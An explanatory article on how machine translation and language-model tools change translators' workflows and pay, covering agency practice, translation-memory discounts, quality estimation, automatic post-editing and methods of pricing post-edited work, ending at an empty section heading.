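# AI tools and the work of professional translators: skills, roles, pay and consent

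## Translators, agencies and machine translation before language models

Professional translators are paid to turn written text in one language into written text in another, and interpreters do the same with speech. Computers have been used in written translation since the 1960s, first to produce rough translations for governments and later to store finished translations for reuse. They now draft a large share of commercial work. Correcting such a draft until it meets an agreed standard is called post-editing, and working without a draft is called translating from scratch. Since late 2022 some of the drafts have come from language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can translate, edit and assess text on instruction. By then the trade had long-standing habits about how to buy and pay for translation and who keeps the savings from a new tool.

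### Who translates, and for whom

Some translators, known as in-house translators, hold salaried posts in companies, ministries or international organisations. Others are employed by agencies, which sell translation to clients. Many more are freelancers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Interpreters and Translators*, counted 73,900 jobs in 2025 and reported that 28 percent were self-employed, but these figures also cover interpreters, many of whom work for schools and hospitals. Agencies in Europe rely heavily on freelancers. Of the 264 agencies that answered ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2022* (2022), only 7 percent did all their work in-house.

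In a typical job, a client, such as a manufacturer that needs a machine's manual in French, sends the text to an agency. A project manager there quotes a price, prepares the files and offers the work to a freelancer, who translates it and sends it back. The agency may have a second person check the translation before delivery. The client pays the agency, and the agency pays the freelancer. *Because We're Worth It* (Lambert and Walker, 2022), an article on freelance rates in the United Kingdom, describes the agency as a gatekeeper because the freelancer reaches the client through it.

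Work can pass through more than one agency before it reaches a translator. ELIS Research found that agencies got about 22 percent of their business from other agencies, up from 18 percent in 2020, so two companies may take a margin before the translator is paid. Freelancers in the same survey got about 45 percent of their business directly from clients. However, 81 percent of these freelancers belonged to a national association, and those outside the associations may well find it harder to get direct clients.

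Freelance translators tend to earn less from agencies than from direct clients. Lambert and Walker cite a 2020 survey of 1,510 freelancers by Inbox Translation, in which the median rate for general text was 6.3 pence a word from agencies and 9 pence from direct clients. In return, the agency finds the client, manages the project and takes responsibility for the result. But the survey also found that agencies were 2.5 times as likely as direct clients to ask a translator for a lower rate. Freelancers cannot easily respond as a group, because competition law treats them as separate businesses and forbids them to fix prices together. In the 1990s the US Federal Trade Commission ruled that the International Association of Conference Interpreters had broken the law by publishing minimum rates.

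Translators had weak bargaining power before any of this software existed. In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed a panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to advise the government on machine translation. In its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, the panel observed that a buyer who uses freelancers "never pays for time not spent in translating". It also found far more translators than work. About 500 were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator, and the government's main translation service had 4,000 under contract but used about 300 in an average month.

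### Payment by the word

ALPAC gave the government's translation prices per thousand words, from $9 to $66, and translation is still usually priced by the word. American translators have traditionally charged by the word and interpreters by the hour or day, according to *An Hourly Fee for Translation?* (2016) in The ATA Chronicle, the American Translators Association's magazine. In a 2024 survey, 91 percent of agencies still used per-word rates, according to *How Much Does Translation Cost*, a buyers' guide from Slator, a firm that follows the industry.

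The reason is mostly convenience. McKay (2008), in *Paid by the word or paid by the hour?*, a translator's advice to other freelancers, points out that a price per word of the source text tells everyone the cost in advance, down to the cent. Many translators like it too. Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, surveyed freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland, and when they asked the Belgians which method suited translation best, 51 of 104 chose the word and 32 the hour. (The Swiss preferred to charge by the line, which is the same idea with a longer unit.)

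Translators who are paid by the word bear the risk of a hard text. Their effective hourly rate is the rate per word multiplied by the number of words they finish in an hour. At €0.10 a word, someone who translates 300 words an hour earns €30 an hour. If the next text is a dense contract and their speed drops to 150 words an hour, they earn €15. But a translator who finds a faster way of working keeps the whole gain, as long as the rate per word stays the same.

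### The discount for a near match

Translation memory software spread in the 1990s, when, as Garcia (2009) recounts in *Beyond Translation Memory*, the digital revolution caused a huge rise in the demand for translation. The software divides a text into segments, usually sentences, and saves each one with its translation in a database, the translation memory. If a translator renders "Press the green button" in a manual as *Appuyez sur le bouton vert*, the program offers the same French when the sentence appears again forty pages later or in next year's manual. This is an exact match. If the new sentence is "Press the red button", the program shows the old segment with its translation and marks the word that differs, and the translator changes *vert* to *rouge*. Translators call this a fuzzy match, and the program scores it between 0 and 100 percent. Formulas vary, but a simple count gives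 75 percent here, because three of the four words agree.

*Translation memory discounts* (McKay 2008) uses the two button sentences to illustrate the client's side of a contentious issue. The second sentence arguably requires translating only one word, so the client sees no reason to pay for four. Agencies based their rates on this reasoning. Before offering a job, the agency compares the text with the memory and counts how many words fall into each band of matches. New words earn the full rate, and matches above a threshold, commonly 75 percent, earn a fraction of it. With invented but ordinary figures, a job of 1,000 words at 10 cents might contain 600 new words, 300 in near matches at 60 percent of the rate and 100 in exact matches at 30 percent. The freelancer then earns €60 + €18 + €3, or €81 instead of €100.

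Whether €81 is a fair price depends on how long the work takes. A translator paid a fraction *f* of the full rate has to work 1/*f* times as fast to earn the same per hour, so at 60 percent of the rate, the translator must work two thirds faster. At exactly that speed the client gets the whole saving, and at any lower speed the translator earns less per hour than before the tool existed.

The match score is a poor measure of how long a translation takes. Guyon, writing on the Canadian government's language site, says it is silly to conclude that only a quarter of the work remains when one word of a four-word sentence has changed. If "Press the green button" becomes "Press the green key", one English word has changed, but three of the five words in the French translation, *Appuyez sur la touche verte*, are new. The translator also has to read the whole sentence and decide whether the stored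 translation was right.

Translators did gain from translation memory software. In *Translators on translation memories* (2006), a study of messages on the online forum Lantra-L, contributors often named higher productivity on repetitive texts as a key advantage, even though clients and agencies had responded by seeking discounts. By 2022 only 12 percent of the freelancers in the ELIS Research sample never used a translation memory, and Girletti and Lefer found that Belgian agencies applied match discounts in 160 of the 223 translation arrangements that freelancers described. Translation memory was the first tool to lower translators' pay across the trade. It also gave agencies a method they could reuse, in which software estimates the remaining work, the agency sets the price from that estimate, and the translator bears the loss if the estimate is too low.

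### Machine translation from 1966 to 2022

A translation memory only returns what a person once wrote, whereas machine translation software produces the translation itself. The early systems relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules, and ALPAC printed samples of their output. One system, translating a Russian article about space biology, gave several English words wherever it could not select one. Its list of seeds used in the experiments included "onion/bow", because one Russian word means both.

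The committee found that a Georgetown University project, after eight years of work, still had to resort to post-editing in 1962, and that the post-edited translation took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary one. The report ended substantial American funding of machine translation research for some twenty years, according to Hutchins's history of it, *ALPAC* (1996).

One of the committee's experiments, published as the appendix *Translation Versus Postediting of Machine Translation* (National Academies Press), bears directly on pay. Twenty-three people, most of them working translators, translated one passage of a Russian book on cybernetics from scratch and post-edited a machine translation of another. The mean speed was 8.7 words a minute for both tasks. But the four fastest translators slowed from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when they post-edited, while the four slowest sped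 up from 5.3 to 8.5. Most of those who commented found post-editing tedious.

The questionnaire then asked whether they would do such work regularly at a lower rate. Of the 20 who answered, 11 said yes, and six of those would have accepted half their normal rate or less. Only one of the 11 would have earned as much per hour as before. Another, who post-edited slightly more slowly than he translated, would have accepted a third of his normal rate, cutting his hourly earnings by about two thirds. The sample was small and the offer was hypothetical, but these translators were willing to accept a discount that the time saved did not justify, decades before machine translation was good enough for most commercial work.

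Some institutions persisted with machine translation, and the European Commission and the Pan American Health Organization were using it with human correction from the late 1970s. Statistical systems then replaced the hand-written rules. They learned from large collections of human translations which phrases tended to correspond, and chose the most likely combination for each new sentence. Free web versions reached the general public in the 2000s. From 2016, Google and others introduced neural systems, which train a network on the same kind of material and produce much smoother sentences. Lesznyák (2026) reports in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* that agencies began to build post-editing into everyday work with the statistical systems in some language pairs, but only with the neural ones in others. OpenAI released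 ChatGPT in November 2022. Unlike a dedicated translation system, a language model of this kind can also follow instructions about tone or terminology and revise an existing translation.

### Light and full post-editing

As post-editing became a commercial service, buyers and agencies needed a way to specify how much correction they wanted. The international standards body ISO (2017) published standard 18587, which sets requirements for full human post-editing and for the skills of post-editors. Full post-editing should produce a result equivalent to a human translation. The standard also defines light post-editing, which should produce a text that the reader can understand, whatever its style. ISO has since marked the standard for revision.

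The manual illustrates the difference between light and full post-editing with a French sentence that a machine translates as "Push on the green button". A light post-editor leaves this alone because the meaning is clear, while a full post-editor changes it to "Press the green button". If the machine writes "red" for *vert* ("green"), both must correct it. They can only notice that error by reading the French, so light post-editing saves less time than its name suggests. In the 1966 experiment, eight of the 23 participants reported that they almost had to translate the original to edit the machine's version properly.

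### Post-editing and pay on the eve of ChatGPT

Pressure to post-edit at lower rates predates language models. In 2021 the Hungarian agency Hunnect surveyed 150 professional translators, and Lesznyák reports that 78 percent of those who had post-edited did so because their agency had told them to. Only 14 percent said using machine translation was their own decision. ELIS Research surveyed the trade in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and freelancers named the growth of post-editing as the biggest change in their working practice. How to pay for it was already hotly disputed. Most agencies preferred a special word rate for post-editing, which is easy to apply but ignores how much correction a text needs. Hourly pay looked unlikely to become standard. Lambert and Walker argued, also in 2022, that free machine translation had driven prices down, but their paper is conceptual and does not separate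 that effect from others, such as competition from amateurs on online platforms.

Machine translation was still used in only a minority of projects. Agencies told ELIS Research that they used it in 22 percent of their projects and freelancers said 23 percent, while universities and other training institutes guessed 55 percent for the profession as a whole. In later editions of the survey, which Lesznyák summarises, the share passed 30 percent in 2023, reached 40 percent in 2024 and went above half in 2025. Agencies and freelancers both saw signs in 2021 that rates were recovering from the pandemic, and both expected increases in 2022, which ELIS Research thought might end years of stagnant and falling rates. The neural systems that agencies were already adopting and the language models that followed are therefore both possible causes of a fall in rates after 2022.

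## The steps of a post-editing job that uses a language model

Suppose a manufacturer asks an agency to translate a 10,000-word machine manual into French. Translation software splits the text into about 700 segments. Before a freelancer opens the file, several programs may have drafted, scored and rewritten the French. Agencies combine these steps differently, and some skip the middle ones, so this job is only one example. Its figures are invented.

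### Pre-translation

The agency, or sometimes the client, usually decides to pre-translate before anyone offers the job to a freelancer. A project manager loads the manual with the client's translation memory and glossary. The memory supplies exact or near matches for 200 segments, and the other 500 go to machine translation.

The agency may produce the machine translation with a dedicated neural system or a language model. Kenny (2025), in *Technologies and the Future of Translation*, says that language models, unlike dedicated neural systems, learn mainly from text in one language at a time. The agency can tell a language model to address the machine's operator as *vous* and to translate "button" as *bouton*, never *touche*. It can also send the whole manual with each segment. This matters in French because the translation of "It must be dry" depends on whether "it" refers to a masculine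 or a feminine noun, which may be two sentences earlier.

Some workflows use both a dedicated translation system and a language model. In *It Takes Two (2025)*, the dedicated system writes the draft and GPT-4o edits it to fit a list of required terms. A separate program then checks the formatting codes and the terms before accepting the result.

Pre-translation produces a file with French in all 700 rows. The freelancer can normally see which rows came from the memory and which from a machine, but may not see the instructions used to produce them. Mistakes are also harder to spot than they once were. Any reader could tell something was wrong with the "onion/bow" of the 1960s, but a language model picks one meaning and writes a smooth sentence around it.

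### Quality estimation

The agency does not want to pay a person to read every machine-translated segment with equal care, so it runs quality estimation, in which a program compares the English with the French and returns a score, sometimes with the suspected errors marked. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), the report of a yearly research competition, gives the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), which a machine has translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" A good program would score this translation at about 25 percent and mark "I" and "Spanish" as the errors.

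Older programs that rate translations learn to predict the scores people gave to past translations. Newer ones use a language model as a judge. The judge in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, lists each error with its type and severity and gives a score from 0 to 100. It also checks whether the translation followed the instructions, which a single score from an older program cannot show.

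Neither kind of automatic judge is reliable on single segments. Lavie and colleagues found that language models were best at judging which translation system was better overall. For individual segments, simpler programs that compared the output with a human translation agreed better with human raters, but a live job has no human translation to compare with. On some test sets, automatic judges could also give high scores to fluent text that had little to do with the source.

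Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, tested quality estimation on the kind of text that agencies handle, such as technical documentation and software menus. They took machine translations that professionals had corrected and checked whether each program scored the corrected version above the original. COMETKiwi, a widely used program from 2022, did little better than chance on the company's own data, and a scorer built on the language model GPT-4.1 did worse. COMETKiwi gave identical scores to two French sentences when only one had the special space that French requires before an exclamation mark. It hardly distinguished correct long numbers from incorrect ones. In one case the English sentence contained a blank, and COMETKiwi gave a higher score to a German version that had filled the blank with an invented word.

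Hämmerl and colleagues then built pairs of translations that differed only in details like these. COMETKiwi chose the right one 45 percent of the time on the company's data and 30 percent on public data. Retraining on similar examples raised this to 90 and 86 percent, so an agency can fix many of its program's weaknesses once it has found them. A high score from a program without such retraining is weak evidence that the part numbers and pressure settings in a manual are right.

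### Automatic post-editing

A second model may now correct the draft. It receives the English, the French and sometimes the errors that quality estimation marked, and returns a new French segment. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) describes a two-stage method in which a diagnosis of the errors guides the edit. The Canadian company Cohere trained its translation model to repair drafts both with and without marked errors, according to *North Small Translate* (2026).

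Language models can post-edit very well. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, asked three professional translators to rank five Korean versions of 886 English segments, with 1 as the best rank. Versions edited by GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, averaged 2.39 when the model worked segment by segment and 2.22 when it also had the whole document. Versions edited by a professional averaged 2.58. Adding the document multiplied the cost by about 44, and the improvement in rank was not statistically significant.

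Context did help in some cases. Without the document, the model translated "What did you plan on using this time?" as a formal question about what someone planned to *do*. With the document, it kept "use" and matched the casual tone. But a long context can also cause errors. One short headline, "A final push for female equality", came back as two full sentences about the World Bank, with material taken from elsewhere in the article. The Korean was fluent, and an automatic metric still gave it about 0.78, compared with around 0.9 for good translations in the study. The weaker open models produced most of the rewrites that strayed far from the source. In longer documents, GPT-4o-mini often returned the draft unchanged, errors included.

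Automatic editors also change what was already right. Lavie and colleagues found that systems struggled to make small corrections even when the errors were marked for them. In the manual, such an editor might replace the client's approved word for a valve with a synonym that reads well but makes the manual inconsistent. Following a client's terms remains hard for these models. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), an account by the German university FAU of a competition on English–Turkish scientific texts, concluded that models were still well behind human experts at following expert terminology.

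The freelancer often sees only the second model's final version. Unless the agency keeps the earlier draft, nobody later in the process can tell which sentences that model changed.

### Publish, check or translate

The agency now uses the scores to sort the segments. Suppose 300 of the 500 machine-translated segments score high enough to publish as they are, 150 go to the freelancer to check, and 50 score so low that the freelancer should translate them from scratch. Including the 200 matches from the translation memory, the freelancer is responsible for 400 of the 700 segments. The agency may lock the other 300, which contain more than 4,000 words, or leave them out of the file.

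Researchers now treat the decision to publish as a separate task. The WMT26 competition (2026) asked programs to find segments that could go out "without further human intervention". A segment counted as error-free only if human raters had scored it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors, including failures to follow the instructions. The organisers warned that this threshold suits their own rating scheme and should not be applied to other scores without checking. An agency that copies the number may publish far more errors than it expects.

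In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) built a very cheap language-model judge for this kind of sorting. Another entry, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), runs one model over each segment three times, merges the results, and labels the segment error-free if no error remains.

If 95 percent of the 300 segments published without human review are sound, 15 faulty ones reach the manual's readers. A stricter threshold might pass only 150 segments, of which 99 percent are sound. One or two faulty segments would then get through, but the freelancer would have 150 more to check. The agency chooses the threshold, and the freelancer usually has no say.

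The 15 will not be a random sample of errors either, because they are the ones the judge cannot detect. If the same model or a similar one wrote the draft, it may be unable to detect them too. Hämmerl and colleagues cite research by Schmidt and colleagues which found that human raters tend to err independently, while automatic metrics tend to make the same mistakes. A second machine check therefore adds less safety than a second human reader would.

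### The human edit and the final check

The freelancer opens the file in ordinary translation software, with English on one side and French on the other. *LangMark* (2025), a collection of post-edited translations, includes the instructions its post-editors received. They had to compare each machine suggestion with the source, review the near matches from the translation memory, and follow the client's glossary, style guide and list of words to leave untranslated. The result had to read as if originally written in the target language. The post-editors also received a warning that the system was general-purpose and might not use the client's terms.

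The freelancer can normally change anything within a segment. In *APEX-VW* (2026), which recorded post-editing of English health texts into Spanish, the linguists could also split and join segments, but could edit the source only to repair faults left by file conversion. Freelancers cannot change segments that somebody else has already approved. If a locked segment uses *levier* for a part and the freelancer has chosen *manette*, the manual will contain both terms unless a later reader notices. Automatic marking may not help, since FACET's list of marked errors omits some consistency errors that have no single position in the text.

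Fluent drafts make post-editing harder to do well, because a smooth sentence doesn't prompt the translator to check the source the way an awkward one does. If a model turns "Do not open the valve while the pump is running" into a fluent French sentence but drops the negative, the translator will catch the error only by comparing the French carefully with the English.

Chatbot rewrites can also be hard to check. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) interviewed six professional translators before designing the editing tool described in *CHORUS*, and several said that chatbots combine every kind of change in one new version. One complained, "I cannot tell if it is fixing terminology or just changing the style", and ended up rechecking the whole sentence, which used up some of the time that the draft had saved.

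After the edit, software compares numbers, punctuation, formatting codes and required terms across the two languages. These checks catch some of what quality estimation misses, and Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that such rules may still be useful alongside trained models. The checks would not catch the missing negative, because every number and term in that sentence is correct. A second person may then read the translation. In APEX-VW, two linguists post-edited the texts, and a third proofread them and made the terminology consistent. If the agency drops that reader to save money, or gives the reader only the segments the freelancer edited, nobody reads the 300 published segments before they go to the client.

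Wang and colleagues describe professional translators as solely responsible for the final outcome. That is fair when the translator has read everything, but much less fair to a freelancer who is named on a manual and has not read two-fifths of it.

### What translators use language models for when they choose

Translators who decide for themselves when to use a language model often use it for tasks other than translation. Rivas Ginel and Moorkens (2024), in *A year of ChatGPT*, studied posts on Facebook and the translators' site ProZ.com and surveyed 252 professionals, most of them freelancers. Among those who had tried ChatGPT, 53 percent had used it for inspiration, 45 percent for a group of small tasks that included summarising, drafting emails and looking up terms, 41 percent for rephrasing, and 30 percent for understanding technical expressions. Only 23 percent had used it to translate,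 which is 34 people, or 13.5 percent of the whole sample.

A translator working into Slovak described a typical lookup. When the translator could only half remember the name of a machine part, they gave ChatGPT the first letters and the part's purpose and got back several candidates, some of them quite wrong. A search engine cannot suggest names from clues like these. The translator checked the candidates, so a wrong one wasted a few seconds. An invented term in a pre-translated segment is more dangerous because it is already in the text and gets checked only if someone suspects it.

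A later article by Rivas Ginel and Moorkens, *Translators' trust and distrust in the times of GenAI*, reports that trust in these tools for core translation tasks was generally low, and that data privacy and job security were prominent worries. A separate survey by Michael Farrell in early 2024, described in AUSIT's *Survey reveals mixed feelings among translators about GenAI tools*, found that 29.4 percent of professional translators used generative AI, mainly to write and refine text. Both surveys were done when the tools were much weaker, and the first recruited mostly through LinkedIn and drew a young sample, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many translators use the tools today. The pattern of use is more informative, since translators who had a choice mostly did the translating themselves and used the model for related tasks.

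### CHORUS

Wang and colleagues tried to build a tool, CHORUS, around that preference. The six translators they interviewed all used general chatbots as their main AI aid, and wanted to see what each suggestion was for and to stop having to repeat their preferences. In CHORUS, seven agents (copies of a language model with different instructions) comment on a machine draft. Each agent reviews one aspect of it: accuracy, terminology, fluency, style, suitability for the audience, local conventions, or layout and formatting. These categories come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a standard scheme for classifying translation errors. The translator sees each suggestion as a set of changes to the current draft and decides which to accept.

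The system also learns from the edits. It measures how long the translator pauses, how much they type and delete, and how often they redo something, and a language model estimates their stress. The system combines these into an effort score, on the theory that corrections that took more effort matter more, and gives the agents the five highest-ranked edits as examples. A style guide shows the translator their recurring corrections and the kinds of error they attend to least. These records help the translator, but an agency with access to them would also see how quickly and how hesitantly each freelancer works.

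For the evaluation, 30 licensed English–Chinese translators each revised 40 sentences, half with CHORUS and half with the GPT-5.3 chatbot. GPT-5.3 wrote all the first drafts. The translators finished 33.8 percent faster with CHORUS and reported a lower workload. Their translations were also slightly closer to professional reference translations. On COMET, a metric trained on human judgments, they averaged 0.852 with CHORUS and 0.837 with the chatbot.

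The comparison favours CHORUS in one respect, because the researchers cleared the chatbot's history between trials and so prevented it from carrying over preferences, as CHORUS is designed to do. They also tested the whole system at once, so the gain may come from the interface and not from the seven agents. They did not compare CHORUS with ordinary post-editing in translation software, because the test sentences had no translation memory or glossary. Professionals in the study worked faster with suggestions sorted by type than with a chatbot, but the test covered only separate sentences in one language pair, so it does not show how either tool would perform on a 10,000-word manual.

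### Confidentiality and models that run locally

A client's unpublished manual may be confidential, and every outside service used on the job receives some of it. The agency chooses the services that pre-translate, score and edit the text, so the freelancer has little control over them. But a freelancer who pastes a paragraph into a public chatbot to ask about a term may break a non-disclosure agreement.

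Translators can run a language model on their own computer, so the text never has to leave it and no internet connection is needed. Sandrini's *Beyond the Cloud* (2025) tested three free models on an ordinary desktop with 32 gigabytes of memory and no separate graphics card, using an Austrian restaurant's website and company bylaws in German and Italian. Speed was the main concern. A translator can do something else while the model drafts a whole text or extracts terms, but waiting for a suggestion at every segment breaks concentration. Sandrini left out the larger version of Llama 3 because it took too long to respond.

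Sandrini scored the local translations by their similarity to the output of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the scores could not show a local model to be better than the online ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and small models have since become more useful for narrow tasks. In the Turkish competition, developers trained a model with four billion parameters, half the size of the Llama 3 model that Sandrini ran, to post-edit with a glossary, and it beat GPT-5.2 at that task. Developers can also shrink larger models to fit, though Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*, warn that there is "no free lunch" when the compression is extreme. For a freelancer, the remaining obstacle may be the technical skill and money needed to set up and maintain such a model, which Sandrini counts as substantial barriers for individuals and small firms.

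## How post-edited work is paid

The freelancer who corrects the manual usually has to accept a price before finding out how good the French draft is. As with any work paid by the word, what that price is worth depends on speed:

effective hourly rate = price per word × words per hour

A translator who charges $0.12 a word and translates 400 words an hour from scratch earns $48 an hour. If an agency pays $0.06 a word for post-editing and the draft raises the translator's speed by 50 percent, to 600 words an hour, the translator earns $36 an hour, or 25 percent less. To earn $48 again, the translator has to reach 800 words an hour. As with match discounts, speed must be multiplied by the old price divided by the new one, here 0.12 ÷ 0.06, or 2. The same calculation applies to prices per line, per page or per minute of video.

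The threshold is actually a little higher, because some tasks take the same time at any price. Suppose a 4,000-word job includes an hour of reading instructions, looking up terms and writing to the project manager. Working from scratch, the translator takes 11 hours in total and earns $480. At half the price, the translator has to finish in five and a half hours to earn the same amount per hour. That leaves four and a half hours for editing, which requires a speed of almost 890 words an hour.

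### Four ways to price the same job

The most common method is a reduced price per word. The agency and its client know the cost in advance, but the translator earns nothing extra when a bad draft takes longer to fix. Opinions differ on how large the reduction should be. According to *Introducing MTPE Pricing in Translator Training* (Girletti and Lefer, 2024; MTPE stands for machine translation post-editing), the French translators' society, the SFT, puts full post-editing at 70 to 80 percent of the normal rate and light post-editing as low as 30 percent. To earn as much per hour as at the normal rate, a translator would have to work 1.25 to 1.43 times as fast on full post-editing and up to 3.3 times as fast on light.

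Other agencies extend the discount grid that they already use for translation memory matches. According to an article from the American Translators Association, some buyers simply assumed that machine output was as good as a memory match of a certain percentage. In the 1,000-word example from the first section, the grid cut the translator's fee from €100 to €81. If the agency also prices the 600 new words as near matches, at 60 percent of the rate, they earn €36 instead of €60 and the whole job pays €57. The translator carries the risk here too, and with less information, because a fixed percentage for all machine output isn't based on any particular sentence, while a memory score measures how closely the new sentence resembles an old one.

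When payment depends on the amount edited, software compares the finished translation with the machine's draft, counts the words that the translator inserted, deleted, replaced or moved, and divides the count by the length of the text. A common version of this measure is Translation Edit Rate (TER). The agency pays more when the draft is poor, so it shares the risk of a bad draft. But the translator earns very little for reading a sentence and finding it correct. If a French draft omits the negative from "Do not open the valve while the pump is running", correcting it might take a minute of careful comparison and change only two words. The method also rewards translators who rewrite good sentences, and nobody knows the final price until the work is done. Some agencies therefore agree a minimum and maximum price with the client beforehand.

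Hourly pay moves the risk of a bad draft to the agency or its client if the translator decides how many hours the job needs, but often the translator does not. Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union* quotes the translator William Bowley, who told colleagues in 2021 that agencies often have "their own expectations of x words per hour". An agency that pays $48 an hour and expects 800 words in that hour is paying six cents a word, and a translator who needs two hours for those words is not paid for the second, as with a per-word rate. Fast translators also earn less for the same work under hourly pay unless they charge more per hour.

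The table below applies each method to 1,000 words, for the translator who charges $0.12 a word and earns $48 an hour when translating from scratch. The drafts and times are invented. In the third row, the translator gets 40 percent of the full rate for changing up to a quarter of the draft and 80 percent for changing between a quarter and three quarters. Girletti and Lefer used these bands with their students.

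| Payment method | Good draft: 1.25 hours, 10% edited | Clumsy draft: 2.5 hours, 60% edited | Smooth draft with hidden errors: 2 hours, 10% edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.06 a word | $48.00 an hour | $24.00 | $30.00 |
| All words priced as near matches, $0.072 | $57.60 | $28.80 | $36.00 |
| By amount edited | $38.40 | $38.40 | $24.00 |
| $48 an hour | $48.00 | $48.00 | $48.00 |

Payment by amount edited protects the translator from a clumsy draft but works badly for a smooth one with hidden errors, the kind of bad draft that language models tend to write. Under hourly pay, the client takes the loss, paying $60 for the good draft and $120 for the clumsy one, as much as a translation from scratch would have cost.

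One compromise, which Girletti and Lefer found on the blog of the language company RWS, is to set the price after a trial hour. On a long job, the translator post-edits for an hour, then divides their usual hourly rate by the number of words finished. A translator who normally earns $48 an hour and finishes 600 words would charge $0.08 a word for the rest. This bases the price on the quality of the draft and the translator's own speed, but the rate may be too low if the first hour's text was easier than what follows.

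Girletti and Lefer also tested three of the methods on real work. In spring 2022, 20 master's students in Belgium post-edited a machine translation of a 196-word product description from English into French, to the full standard. Paid €0.08 a word, each would have earned €15.68. Paid €30 an hour, they would have earned €8.63 on average, ranging from €2 to €32.50. Paid by the amount they edited, 18 would have earned €7.84, and the other two, who changed just over a quarter of the draft, would have earned €15.68.

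Before they saw these sums, nine of 20 students thought hourly pay was the fairest method and four chose pay by the word. Afterwards, ten of 15 wanted to charge by the word and none by the amount edited. This shift reflects the prices in the exercise more than the merits of the methods. Half the students finished in less than 15 minutes, so for them €0.08 a word came to more than €60 an hour, double the hourly rate on offer. The recorded times were also too short, because MateCat, the editing software, did not count time spent reading segments that students left unchanged.

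### The agencies' case for lower prices

Agencies argue that if a machine draft lets a translator finish more words in an hour, a lower price per word can leave the translator better off and still make the translation cheaper. The agency Translated, which developed MateCat, calls its version Fair Rate and promises to split the additional profit equally. In its example, Hanna translates 600 words an hour from English into Italian and earns €24, or €0.04 a word. If better machine translation raises her speed to 900 words, she would earn €36 an hour at the old price. Under Fair Rate the price falls to about €0.033 a word and she earns €30, so she keeps half of the extra €12.

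An equal split of the gain from faster work keeps the price per word above half the old price. If a translator becomes *s* times as fast, they would earn *s* times their old hourly rate at the old price, and an equal split leaves them with (1 + *s*) ÷ 2 times the old rate. The new price per word must then be (1 + *s*) ÷ (2*s*) of the old one, which is 83 percent for Hanna, whose *s* is 1.5. This fraction approaches a half as *s* grows but never reaches it, so an agency that halves its price always leaves the translator with less than half of the gain. At 60 percent of the old price, the split is equal only if the translator works five times as fast.

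Pay depends heavily on how the agency measures speed. Translated, a translation agency, records the time that professionals take to check and correct each segment, divides it by the number of words, and averages the results. A translator with a harder text than average, or a worse draft, gets no extra pay for the additional time. If the company's records leave out time spent reading unchanged segments, as the students' records did, they overstate how fast people work. This problem grows as drafts improve, because more segments are left unchanged.

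*How do LSPs compute MT discounts?* (Scansani and Mhedhbi, 2020) describes a more elaborate procedure used by the agency Acolad. (LSPs, or language service providers, are translation agencies.) Acolad first used automatic metrics to check whether a machine translation system was good enough to use. Linguists then estimated how much editing each sentence in a test set needed, and post-edited a sample while software recorded their time and changes. Acolad compared the results with an estimate of how fast people translate from scratch, and used the comparison to set a discount. This is much better than a guess because it ties the discount to a measured gain. However, Girletti and Lefer note that each discount was based on the work of two linguists and then applied to every job with the same system and language pair.

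Years earlier, Translated had tried to let translators set the discount themselves. According to MultiLingual's 2014 article *Post-editing MT*, the company offered them a choice between their full rate for translating 1,000 words from scratch and the same rate for fewer "weighted words" if they post-edited, then studied which offers they accepted. This is a reasonable way to find out what discount translators will accept, but they may accept one that the time saved does not justify, as those in ALPAC's experiment were willing to do.

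Agencies' own clients also press them for low prices quoted in advance. For *In search of a fair MTPE pricing model*, Sakamoto and Bawa Mason (2024) held a focus group with representatives of eight agencies. The representatives considered hourly pay and payment by amount edited the least useful methods, though they recognised that word rates have drawbacks for freelancers. Sakamoto and Bawa Mason also found that agencies use different pricing models for different parties, partly to manage translators' motivation. A freelancer who does not know how the agency charges the client cannot tell who keeps the savings.

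### A subtitler's pay cut

Some cuts go far beyond what an equal split would allow. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, told the Financial Times for its 2026 newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* that one big agency in the sector cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. To earn as much per hour as before, a subtitler has to work about 3.3 times as fast.

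A subtitler who wants to earn $25 an hour can spend 12 minutes on each minute of video at a rate of $5 per video minute, but 3.6 minutes at $1.50. That time has to include watching the scene, checking the Czech against the English and correcting it. In a reply to Lobasso's ProZ.com thread *Subtitling rate per minute (again I know…)*, a subtitler used word counts from past projects to calculate that $5 a minute came to about 8.3 cents per word of finished subtitles for an average film or show. By the same count, $1.50 a minute is about 2.5 cents per word.

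The speed also depends on the quality of the draft. The Czech agency Presto describes on its blog a project in which the machine-made subtitles were mistranslated, badly timed and full of grammatical errors. Experienced post-editors needed four to six hours to correct one episode, but they were paid per minute of content, and several freelancers found the project unworkable. At Čermoch's new rate, a 45-minute episode pays $67.50, which would be $11 to $17 an hour if it took that long to correct.

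Other translators told the Financial Times similar stories. One, who translates legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies had cut per-word rates by about half when they brought in post-editing. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, called post-editing "two or three times harder than pure translation work" for half the pay. People with the worst cuts have the most reason to talk to a journalist, but these interviews give rates before and after the change for the same kind of work, which few surveys do.

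Survey evidence on subtitlers is consistent with their accounts but does not confirm the size of the cuts. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (2026) presents the first Europe-wide survey of people who translate for film and television. It reports large differences between countries, persistent insecurity despite high levels of education, and only a weak link between experience and income. If experience hardly raises income, a subtitler cannot expect to make up for a cut like Čermoch's by staying in the trade longer.

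### Rates in Belgium, Switzerland and France

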